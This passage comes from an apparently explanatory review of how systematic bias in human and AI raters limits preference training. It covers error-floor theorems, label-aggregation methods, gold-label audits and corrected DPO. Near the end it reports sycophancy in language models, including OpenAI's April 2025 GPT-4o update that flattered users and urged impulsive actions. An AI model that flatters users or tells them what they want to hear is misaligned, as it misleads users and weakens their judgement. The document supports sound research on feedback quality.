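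The same reasoning applies to human raters, even though they are not adversaries, if the developer can put an upper limit on their error rate. Suppose no more than 15% of the labels on any pair are wrong. If 70% of the recorded labels favour an answer, its true share is between 55% and 85%, so the order is settled. If 45% favour it, the true share is between 30% and 60%, and the order remains uncertain however many labels the developer collects. A limit on the bias therefore leaves a floor only on the close pairs. However, the developer cannot determine that limit from the labels alone.

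### A theorem that assumes its conclusion

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, argues that any system that learns mainly from human signals has a positive error floor, regardless of its size or how much data it has. The main theorem makes three assumptions. First, all information about the target must pass through human feedback. Second, with enough data, training reaches the lowest possible error against that feedback. Third, every system that reaches this lowest error does worse against the target than the best possible system, by at least γ > 0.

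By the theorem, the trained system does worse than the best possible system by at least γ. This follows from the assumptions, but the third assumption already contains it. The proof gives no evidence on whether real human feedback satisfies that assumption.

The paper also attributes the floor more generally to human feedback losing some of the information about the target. But losing information is not enough to create a floor, as the 51% rater shows. If ratings equal the true score plus noise that averages zero, ordinary least-squares training recovers the true score, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. Yet the paper counts random annotation noise as one of three components of the floor, along with distorted preferences and the limits of language.

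Another theorem, Theorem 7, is false as stated. It assumes that raters score each policy at its true utility plus a bias, and states that whenever the bias varies between policies, the policy with the highest score has a lower true utility than the best one. But if the bias equals the true utility, three policies worth 1, 2 and 3 get scores of 2, 4 and 6. The bias varies, yet the policy with the highest score is still the best one.

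The paper derives its floor in six mathematical frameworks, and the one based on causal inference does use the right criterion. This framework assumes that for some inputs, two different correct outputs would lead to the same distribution of human labels. That would create a floor, but the paper again only assumes that people label this way.

The experiments don't supply the missing evidence. Rodriguez Dominguez trained three small reward models on human comparisons of chatbot answers and tested how often they agreed with comparisons held back from training. A "hybrid" version also used a small language model's estimate of how probable each answer's text was. All accuracies on this dataset are between 0.349 and 0.465, while random guessing would score about 0.5. With 300 test pairs, the standard error is about 0.03, so scores of 0.40 or less are unlikely to be bad luck. Reversing every choice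 would have given higher accuracy, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

The scores also do not level off as a floor would suggest. These are the results for the largest of the three reward models:

| Training comparisons | Accuracy, human labels only | Accuracy, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| 4,000 | 0.397 | 0.409 |
| 8,000 | 0.444 | 0.428 |
| 16,000 | 0.457 | 0.465 |

At 8,000 comparisons, all three models did better with human labels alone. A more basic problem is that the test comparisons come from the same dataset as the training comparisons. A reward model that copied the raters' biases perfectly would get the best possible score on this test, so the test can't measure how far the raters are from any other target.

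Another experiment does have an independent target. A scoring system must pick the correct one of two solutions to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems. The human-only score picked correctly 69.6% of the time. When Rodriguez Dominguez added a second signal, accuracy rose to 98.3% with equal weights and 100% with three-quarters of the weight on the new signal.

But the second signal was one if the solution's final answer matched the answer key and zero otherwise, and the test was to find the solution that matched the key. A perfect score was therefore certain once that signal had enough weight. The result illustrates that feedback which reveals the target removes the error. It does not show that 69.6% is a floor for human feedback, because the experiment did not vary the amount of human data.

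### One label for each target

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, starts from the limits of human attention. People compress what they want into a judgement and then express the judgement as feedback, and each of these stages can carry only so much information. Suppose there are M equally likely targets, and the feedback carries at most C bits about which one is right. In the simplest version of Cao's bound, a learner that has to name the target will be wrong with a probability of at least

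1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

This is Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. It does not include the size of the training set, and Cao concludes that more data cannot lower the error below this level while C and M stay the same.

The inequality is correct, but C measures the information in a single piece of feedback. In Cao's definitions, the learner acts on one label about the current target, and each training example has its own newly drawn target. Labels about other targets carry no information about the current one, which is why more of them don't help.

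In preference learning, thousands of labels usually bear on the same target, such as what careful evaluators value in a medical answer. If m labels are independent once the target is given, together they can carry up to m × C bits, and the bound becomes

1 − (m × C + 1) / log₂ M

If there are 1,024 possible targets (10 bits) and each label carries at most half a bit, a learner with one label must be wrong at least 85% of the time. This lower bound falls to 40% with 10 labels and to zero with 18.

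The learner can fail even when the bound is zero. Suppose the 1,024 targets come in pairs, and the two targets in each pair always produce the same labels. The learner can narrow the choice to one pair but has to guess between its members, so it will be wrong half the time with any number of labels. This error comes from the identical feedback, not from the capacity of a single label.

Cao's bound applies when every target comes with only one piece of feedback. For example, it would apply to a system that had to infer what each new user wanted from a single click, though a second click could help.

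### A bound that shrinks

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, comes closest to the two-world argument. The paper describes a "plus" world and a "minus" world whose rewards differ only on a fraction α of questions, the hard ones. A policy suited to the wrong world loses γ on average. The main theorem states that after n queries to the raters, the worst-case loss is at least

(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ)

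where κ is a positive number that depends on the strength of the bias.

This bound shrinks quickly as n grows. If 5% of questions are hard and the bias is 10 percentage points, both among the values Gaikwad proposes for simulations, the bound is 0.17γ at 100 queries, 0.004γ at 1,000, and practically zero at 10,000. Because the bound vanishes with more data, it does not support the paper's subtitle, *Why the Gap Always Wins*.

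The paper's definitions imply a stronger result, that labels on hard questions can favour the same answer at the same rate in both worlds. The labels favour the truly better answer with probability ½ + ε in the plus world and ½ − ε in the minus world. If ε = 0.1, and A is the better answer in the plus world but B is better in the minus world, then 60% of the labels favour A in both worlds, because only 40% favour B in the minus world.

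The observable labels are therefore the same in both worlds. The proof treats them as different because it tracks whether each label favours the truly better answer, which the learner can't see. When the rewards on hard questions are exactly reversed between the worlds, as in Gaikwad's proposed simulation, the two-world argument gives a worst-case loss of at least γ/2 for any number of queries, so the floor is real and larger than the theorem states.

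The same mistake undermines the proposed remedy. Gaikwad introduces a "calibration oracle" that flags the hard questions, and argues that a majority vote on those questions will identify the right world after a limited number of queries. But the vote favours A in both worlds. The developer learns from the flag where raters may be wrong, but not whether to accept or reverse their majority.

A flag could still help decide where to spend money on better judges. Gaikwad suggests estimating the bias from separately adjudicated comparisons, and those extra verdicts could identify the right world because they come from a different source of feedback.

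### Perfect rankings can hide what matters

A floor can exist even if every rater judges every comparison correctly. Suppose a chatbot can solve problems directly or with a careful method that checks its own work. It can't tell in advance which method will work better. On two problems out of three, the direct method gives a slightly cleaner answer, worth one extra point. On the third, the careful method catches a serious error. Raters who make no mistakes will prefer the direct method in two comparisons out of three.

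If catching the error is worth 10 points, the careful method is better by 8 points over the three problems. If it is worth one point, the direct method is better by one point. The rankings are the same in both cases, so even unlimited rankings cannot determine which method the chatbot should use.

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, prove a general version. They treat post-training as learning which of a model's existing skills to apply to each query, and assume that the model cannot distinguish some queries from each other. They show that, even with unlimited rankings free of noise and bias, for any model and any training algorithm there is some objective on which the result is worse than the best achievable by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of skills. This is a worst-case result, and the loss on a typical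 objective may be much smaller.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the problem helps explain why preference training has improved reasoning less than training on checkable answers has. Habits such as backtracking make many answers slightly worse and a few much better, but rankings record each difference only as a win or a loss, regardless of its size.

Random variation in the raters' choices can help here. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters choose an answer more often the larger its lead over the alternative, so repeated labels reveal the size of that lead. But this works only if the frequency of a choice reflects how much the difference matters. Zhao and colleagues report that their impossibility result still holds under one version of Bradley–Terry noise, so adding noise is not a general solution.

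Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give a good reason to doubt that frequency measures importance. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerously wrong advice. The formula assigns both improvements about the same gap because the choices are about equally unanimous.

They propose asking raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They prove that no algorithm that uses only rankings can always find the most preferred model, but that training on these amounts will find it if the data cover every prompt and every pair of answers. This assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that a $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements.

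To test the idea, Whitfill and Slocum collected amounts for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. Raters reported that giving an amount took about 6–10% longer per pair than making a plain choice. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on the choices alone, so the amounts contain information that the Bradley–Terry method does not extract from choices. The comparison doesn't show that the amounts are close to any independent target, since the raters never had to pay and the model was tested on the same kind of amounts it was trained on.

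Trade-offs between prompts are also common in practice. Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO training run and found that 27% of prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with, although the overall loss fell. Training improved some answers at the expense of others without any data on which mattered more.

### One score for people who disagree

Disagreement between users creates a similar ambiguity. Suppose the target is the answer with the highest average value to all users, and each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Compare two populations:

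| Population | Preferences | Share of labels favouring A | Better answer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 75% of users prefer A by 1 point, 25% prefer B by 5 points | 55% | B, by 0.5 points |
| United | All users prefer A by 0.2 points | 55% | A, by 0.2 points |

If the labels are anonymous and each comes from a different user, the two populations produce the same data. No user makes a systematic mistake, but a developer who wants the answer with the highest average value can't tell which one to choose. If the developer instead wanted the answer that users choose most often, the 55% would be enough to identify it.

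*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. With at least two answers and two types of user, even an unlimited number of anonymous comparisons cannot always reveal the ranking by average value. With unlimited data, standard DPO training instead ranks each answer by how often it beats the alternatives in the dataset, which resembles an election method called the Borda count.

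In one of their examples, a third of users strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Short and long summaries have the highest average value, but DPO favours medium ones because short and long summaries each lose slightly more than half of their comparisons with medium. In another example, increasing one answer's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of two other answers. Collecting more data in the same proportions would not fix either problem.

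With a modest change to the data, a developer can distinguish the two populations in the example above. Each person labels the pair twice, and the developer records which labels come from the same person. If a person's two choices vary independently, both favour A about 40% of the time in the divided population and 30% in the united one.

Shirali and colleagues use linked labels of this kind to estimate how much users disagree and apply an approximate correction to DPO. If every type of user labels every comparison, the researchers can recover the right policy exactly, but their method then learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no method that trains the policy directly can make consistent use of the rest. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more compute and storage.

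### What has to stay fixed

In these results, "irreducible" means that more data from the same feedback process cannot lower the floor. Changing the process can remove it, whether by recording who gave each label, asking how much a difference matters, or letting the learner run its own trials. The new feedback has to differ between the possible worlds the learner is trying to tell apart, so adding more equally hurried raters would not help. About 250 labels from a careful evaluator, however, would distinguish a true 45% from a true 60% with 99% reliability.

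The floor therefore depends partly on cost, since careful evaluators are slower and more expensive than hurried ones. But for some questions, no unaided person can judge the answers well, however much time and money the developer offers.

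## Can systematic error be told apart from sampling error?

A developer can estimate sampling error from the labels alone, because it appears as variation among them. A bias that every rater shares produces no such variation, so detecting it requires outside information about the target or an assumption about how raters err. Several common checks on preference data seem to cover both kinds of error but measure only sampling error.

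### Confidence intervals and learning curves

If 45% of 10,000 labels from the hurried raters favour the correct answer, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 46%. The careful evaluator's 60% is far outside it. The interval is still correct, because it estimates how often these raters would favour the correct answer if they gave unlimited labels. The bootstrap cannot reveal their bias either. It draws many new datasets at random from the existing labels and measures how much the result varies between them, but all of those labels come from the same hurried raters.

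Liu and colleagues describe similar intervals for the scores in a Bradley–Terry model, and these too cover only the scores behind the raters' own choices. Even sampling error is hard to estimate, because developers often choose new comparisons based on earlier ones, and the labels may depend on one another. In an illustrative calculation in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, 1,000 raters who work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The real sampling error is therefore about 4.6 times what the formula for independent raters gives. A developer who knows the groups can allow for this by resampling whole groups instead of single labels, but resampling won't reveal a bias that all the groups share.

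A learning curve plots a model's error against the number of training labels. Developers usually measure that error on held-out labels from the same raters, so a flat stretch may not show the error floor set by the raters' bias. The curve may flatten only because individual labels are partly random, so that even a perfect model of the raters can't predict every choice. If the raters always picked the longer answer, the error would fall to zero despite their bias.

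A curve can also flatten because the model is too simple. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, study how people combine ratings of separate criteria, such as a hotel's cleanliness and location, into an overall score. They prove that for some plausible rules, the best linear model is as bad as random guessing, up to a constant factor. On Tripadvisor ratings, their more flexible method cut the reducible part of the error by as much as 69% compared with linear regression, but this gain was modest next to the noise in the ratings. A wrong model can therefore be hard to spot on a curve that shows only total error. Fitting a richer model is a reasonable way to check for a wrong model, but not for rater bias.

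### Agreement between raters

Developers also have several raters label the same pairs and check how often they agree. This catches raters who guess or misread the instructions. However, two raters who always choose the longer answer agree every time, while two careful raters who are each independently correct 60% of the time agree only 52% of the time.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured shared error among AI judges. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The gold label for each item was the majority verdict of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if their errors had been independent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected with independent errors. Unanimous verdicts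 were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

Kohli converts the correlation into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

With nine judges (k = 9) and an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors (φ = 0.391), the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. Much of the shared error also went in the same direction. On items that every model missed, 51% of the mistakes were wrong answers of "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items overall.

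Kohli needed the gold labels to calculate φ, because they show which verdicts were mistakes. Without them, a panel that agrees because it is right looks the same as one that agrees because it shares a bias. The 100 people may also share biases, and this test would count their biased answers as correct.

### Estimating each rater's accuracy without the answers

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate how accurate each rater is when nobody knows the right answers. Their method can start by provisionally treating the majority verdicts as correct. It estimates each rater's error rates against those verdicts, recalculates the likely answers with more weight on the more accurate raters, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

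A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose that raters answer yes-or-no questions, make errors independently, and are equally likely to err in either direction. Let s be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that it is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect rater. Then for raters i and j,

2 × (rate at which i and j agree) − 1 = sᵢ × sⱼ

With three raters, the agreement rates of the three pairs give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the raters could be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, so the method must assume that raters are usually better than chance.

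It also fails badly if raters share errors. Suppose two raters always choose the more confident answer, which is correct 60% of the time, and a third rater reads carefully and is right 90% of the time, independently of the other two. The first two always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third 58% of the time. The equations then give an accuracy of 100% for the first two and 58% for the careful one.

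According to *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026), the best-known extensions of the method add factors such as item difficulty but still assume independent errors. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of them closely related, in which a method that assumes independence picks the wrong label even when it starts from each judge's true error rates. In Kohli's data, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

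Medical researchers have the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests for a disease that has no definitive test. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. They fitted a model that assumed independence to 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of settings. The standard checks detected a problem in about 65–74% of cases, but they flagged the correct pair of tests only 10–12% of the time and the other pair 50–65% of the time. As in the example of the three raters, this is probably because the model treats the first pair's shared errors as accuracy, which leaves the agreement between the other two tests unexplained. The model overestimated the share of patients that the related tests could detect by a median of 9 percentage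 points.

More elaborate models allow for shared errors, but the analyst has to choose what form the sharing takes. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) report in *Latent Class Analysis* that this choice substantially changes the estimated accuracies, but that with ten tests or fewer it is usually very hard to tell from the data which form is right. They recommend getting definitive results for some of the patients.

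### Preferences and mistakes

The two solutions for the three raters, one with everybody usually right and the other with everybody usually wrong, are an example of a more general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a combination of a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into choices and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the choices, and any reward is compatible with them given a suitable planner, such as one that makes those choices whatever the reward is. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

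When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and argue that this preference favours absurd answers here. One very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and merely acts this way. Another is that they want to do exactly what they do and do it perfectly. A realistic account of the hurried raters, in which they want correct answers but are swayed by confidence, is probably longer because it has to specify how strongly confidence sways them in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann support this last claim with informal arguments and call it a conjecture.

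Their result about reversed preferences is firmer. If a reward and a planner explain someone's choices, so do the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. The second explanation is about as short as the first in any reasonable programming language, so a preference for simplicity can't establish even that the raters like correct answers rather than hate them.

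Which explanation is right makes no difference to predicting the next label. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post by one of the paper's two authors, compares the situation to two theories of physics that make identical predictions, so scientists can use either. But an AI system that acts on people's preferences will behave very differently depending on which reward it adopts.

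Armstrong and Mindermann anticipate the main reply, that a few assumptions about what people want, or about what counts as a mistake, may be enough. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. The paper calls these "normative" because observation alone cannot supply them.

Knowledge of human psychology can help to identify systematic error. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) trains a reward model that gives less weight to a comparison if the winning answer seems to have won because of a known bias. The tests used simulated bias, so the experimenters knew what to look for. With real raters, an experiment can show that an answer's confidence sways people, but whether that influence counts as error depends on what the reward model is meant to learn.

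Another reply is to vary the circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and think the odds are in her favour. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confident play that he holds the one hand that beats hers. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would normally show which she wants. They add that this inference also relies on assumptions, such as that she wants the same thing on both occasions.

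The argument seems least troubling when a developer defines the target by a procedure, such as what an expert would choose after a day of checking. The developer can then carry out that procedure on some pairs and observe the target directly. Choosing the procedure still requires a judgement about values, but the developer makes that judgement openly.

### Gold labels on a random sample

The most direct test for shared bias is to get gold labels for a random sample of comparisons and see how they differ from the ordinary labels. Relatively few are needed to detect a large bias. To distinguish the hurried raters' 45% from the careful evaluator's 60%, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives

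n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 0.15² ≈ 170

comparisons in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. If the developer already has so many ordinary labels that the 45% is practically exact, about 85 gold labels are enough. No number of ordinary labels would reveal the difference.

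Smaller biases require many more comparisons to detect. A difference of 5 points requires about 1,560 comparisons in each group, and a difference of 1 point requires about 39,000.

The sample has to be random because the bias may differ between kinds of question. If experts check only the pairs on which ordinary raters disagree, they will miss the pairs on which everyone makes the same mistake. Biases can also cancel out in an average, as when raters lean 10 points towards confident answers on medicine and 10 points away from them on law. Detecting these biases requires a large enough sample from each subject.

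This kind of audit measures how far the ordinary labels are from the gold labels, so it cannot detect any bias that the two share. Where raters legitimately differ, the developer must also decide whose preferences to target before choosing who provides the gold labels.

### Randomised judging conditions

A developer can also change how people judge and see whether the labels change. For example, half the raters might see answer A first and the other half see it second. If 60% choose A when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, the order affects the labels. The developer can tell, without knowing the right answer, that at least one of those figures is off by 5 percentage points or more, because the order shouldn't affect the target.

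The same approach works for the prompt writer's name, or for padding that lengthens an answer without adding information. Random assignment lets the developer attribute a difference between the groups to the change rather than to who the raters are. The test needs about as many comparisons as a gold-label audit, roughly 170 per condition to detect a 15-point effect.

Changing the time limit is harder to interpret. If raters with two minutes choose the correct answer 45% of the time and raters with twenty minutes choose it 55% of the time, the extra time affects their choices. To conclude that the second figure is closer to the target, the developer has to assume that more time improves judgement. That assumption is usually plausible, but it may not hold if raters get tired or bored.

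These experiments detect only biases that the change affects. Raters who lack the medical knowledge to spot a mistake may miss it whether they have two minutes or twenty, so finding no difference doesn't show that their labels are unbiased.

Randomising can sometimes reduce a bias as well as reveal it. If answer A comes first half the time, the advantage of coming first mostly cancels out. A developer can't randomise an answer's confidence or accuracy in the same way, because they are part of the answer.

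### Combining cheap labels with gold labels

Once a developer has some gold labels, they can correct the cheap ones instead of throwing them away. The simplest method is

corrected estimate = cheap average on all pairs + (gold average − cheap average) on the audited pairs

Suppose that careful evaluators choose the hedged answer on 60% of a large set of medical pairs. Hurried raters choose it on only 45%, because they switch to the confident answer on 15% of the pairs and agree with the careful evaluators on the rest. With 400 audited pairs, the corrected estimate centres on 60% with a standard error of 1.8 points. The 400 gold labels alone would give a standard error of 2.4 points, and it would take about 750 gold labels to match the corrected estimate's standard error.

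The cheap labels help only because they usually match the gold label on the same pair. If they had the same 45% average but were unrelated to the gold labels on individual pairs, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 3.5 points, and the developer would do better to ignore them. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of gold labels needed by more than half.

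Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to DPO in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*. They calculate the training loss on many AI-labelled comparisons. On the comparisons that also have trusted labels, they measure how much the loss changes when the AI's label replaces the trusted one, and subtract the average change from the AI-labelled loss. They also reweight the comparisons with trusted labels to resemble the AI-labelled set, because the answers in the two sets may come from different sources.

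In one experiment, they gave an AI judge a deliberate preference for longer summaries, so that it agreed with the trusted labels only 63% of the time. They then measured how often the trained model's summaries beat reference summaries:

| Share of comparisons with trusted labels | Standard DPO on the mixed labels | Corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% |
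| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Standard DPO trained only on trusted labels reached 81.6%, so the correction with 20% trusted labels closed a little over a quarter of the gap. The "trusted" labels came from another AI model, Claude Haiku 5.5, which stood in for human annotators and also judged the results in the table. When a model from a different company judged them, the correction still helped at every share of trusted labels, but by at most about two points. The experiment is good evidence that the method moves a policy towards whichever source the developer trusts, but it does not show whether that source is right.

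*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar results for image generators, with the largest gains where the cheap labels were furthest from human preferences.

*Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works out how to divide a fixed budget between true answers and cheaper comparisons, in which a person says which of two AI-generated answers is closer to the truth. Comparisons are worth buying if they provide enough information for their price. But however cheap they are, the estimate does not converge on the correct value if the developer buys no true answers, or only a negligible share of them.

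### An audit for stressed raters

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (July 2026) proposes an audit for one shared bias. It hypothesizes that raters under sustained stress, for example from reading about abuse and self-harm, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If a fraction f of the labels come from raters in this state, and the state shifts their choices by δ, the average label shifts by f × δ, however many labels there are. If a fifth of the labels are affected and the shift is 15 points, the average moves by 3 points. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

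The most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for such answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this requires rater identities and work histories, which companies rarely publish. With those records, researchers could use ordinary labels to detect drift, though not a constant bias, because the same person would judge differently at the end of a shift than at the beginning.

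The framework proposes that outsiders test the finished models instead. An auditor would give each model 200 prompts, a quarter of them neutral and the rest about trauma, loneliness or borderline safety issues. The auditor would then measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings. The September 2026 revision still contains only a hypothesis, a protocol and a plan for a pilot, with no results from real data.

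The planned pilot would compare three training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open model. It could show whether the measurements are reliable, but it is a poor test of the hypothesis because another AI model, GPT-4o, rated the new comparisons for the preference-training stage. The framework acknowledges that a positive result would not show that stressed raters were the cause, since companies may deliberately design their models to be warm. A more informative experiment would randomly assign raters to distressing or neutral material, then have them all judge the same pairs. The framework mentions controlled experiments like this as future work, subject to ethical review.

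### When no gold label exists

Sometimes nobody can provide a trusted verdict, even with ample time. Medical statisticians have a method for this situation too, the Hui-Walter method, which applies two imperfect tests to two populations. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of an infection in sheep and goats, lists the method's assumptions. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, the tests must make errors independently, and the infection must be more common in one population than the other. The results then provide six independent proportions, just enough to estimate six unknowns: two error rates for each test and the infection rate in each population.

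The difficult assumption is again independence. The sheep and goat study used two antibody tests, which its researchers could not treat as independent of each other because both measure the same biological process. The researchers did treat these tests as independent of two tests of a different kind. A developer would similarly need judges who fail for different reasons, such as people and a program that checks calculations, but would have no gold labels to confirm that their errors were unrelated.

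Randomised experiments can still be run without gold labels, but they give only a lower limit on the bias. If reversing the order of two answers changes the labels by 10 points, the bias is at least 5 points in one of the orders, and it could be far larger if raters also share a misconception.

Developers can also insert a mistake into good work, so that the right answer is known, and check whether raters prefer the original. This tests for bias on that kind of mistake. To apply the result to naturally occurring mistakes, developers must assume that raters notice them about as easily as the planted ones. The test is also hard to run for mistakes that no one can recognise, because they are hard to plant.

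## Which systematic errors have been measured in human judges?

Researchers have measured habits in real judges similar to those of the hurried raters in the running example. People tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, miss factual mistakes in confidently worded answers, and vote for longer and more cheerful text. Marking a false statement as true is a mistake whatever the reader's tastes, but someone who votes for a long answer may just want one. Many of the best-known figures come from studies with no reference besides the judges' choices, so they can't separate taste from error.

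### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views, and then used these features to predict the crowdworkers' choices. The predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

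No single feature had an effect of more than about 6 percentage points on an answer's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative manner mattered more in some versions of the analysis. Truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. These results don't show whether the crowdworkers were wrong to prefer agreement, because a user who is right should get an answer that agrees.

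Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from flattery in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer endorsed it. The grader matched human verdicts on about 92% of test items. They applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which contains votes by users of a public website who compare answers from two unnamed models, and Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

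In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment. It also depended on what the user had claimed:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
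| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement in HH-RLHF therefore seems justified. The Chatbot Arena voters' preference is harder to justify, since it was strongest in the table where the user's moral claim was invalid. However, an AI grader judged which moral claims were invalid. The gaps are also unadjusted, so some agreeable answers may have won because they were longer or more polite.

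Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the datasets differ partly because of how they were collected. Chatbot Arena voters judge answers to their own messages, while the HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to judge as if they had written the requests. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. But it suggests that the size of this bias depends on the feedback process, and that developers shouldn't apply a figure from one dataset to another.

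People can also like agreeable answers that affect them in ways they might not endorse. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model rated its answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again than those who talked to a less sycophantic one. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. Their ratings are accurate as a measure of immediate satisfaction, but probably biased as a measure of what they would want after hearing the other person's side.

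### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of an episode in which user approval seems to have pushed a deployed model towards sycophancy. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

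Among other changes, the update altered the use of memory and fresher data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, said more simply that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

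Before the launch, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard behaviour tests, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which reflect much the same approval the update had rewarded.

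After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to block a launch over behaviour problems even if A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI gives no figures for how much the thumbs data contributed, and it made several changes at once, so the episode is an example of the bias but does not show how large it is. The test users may have been right about what they liked, but the update did not meet OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

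### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether people miss more factual errors when a text sounds confident. Five language models wrote news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound authoritative or cautious, or left the tone unspecified. Crowdworkers, who were instructed to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, marked the answers they thought contained factual errors. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates.

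| Instructed tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

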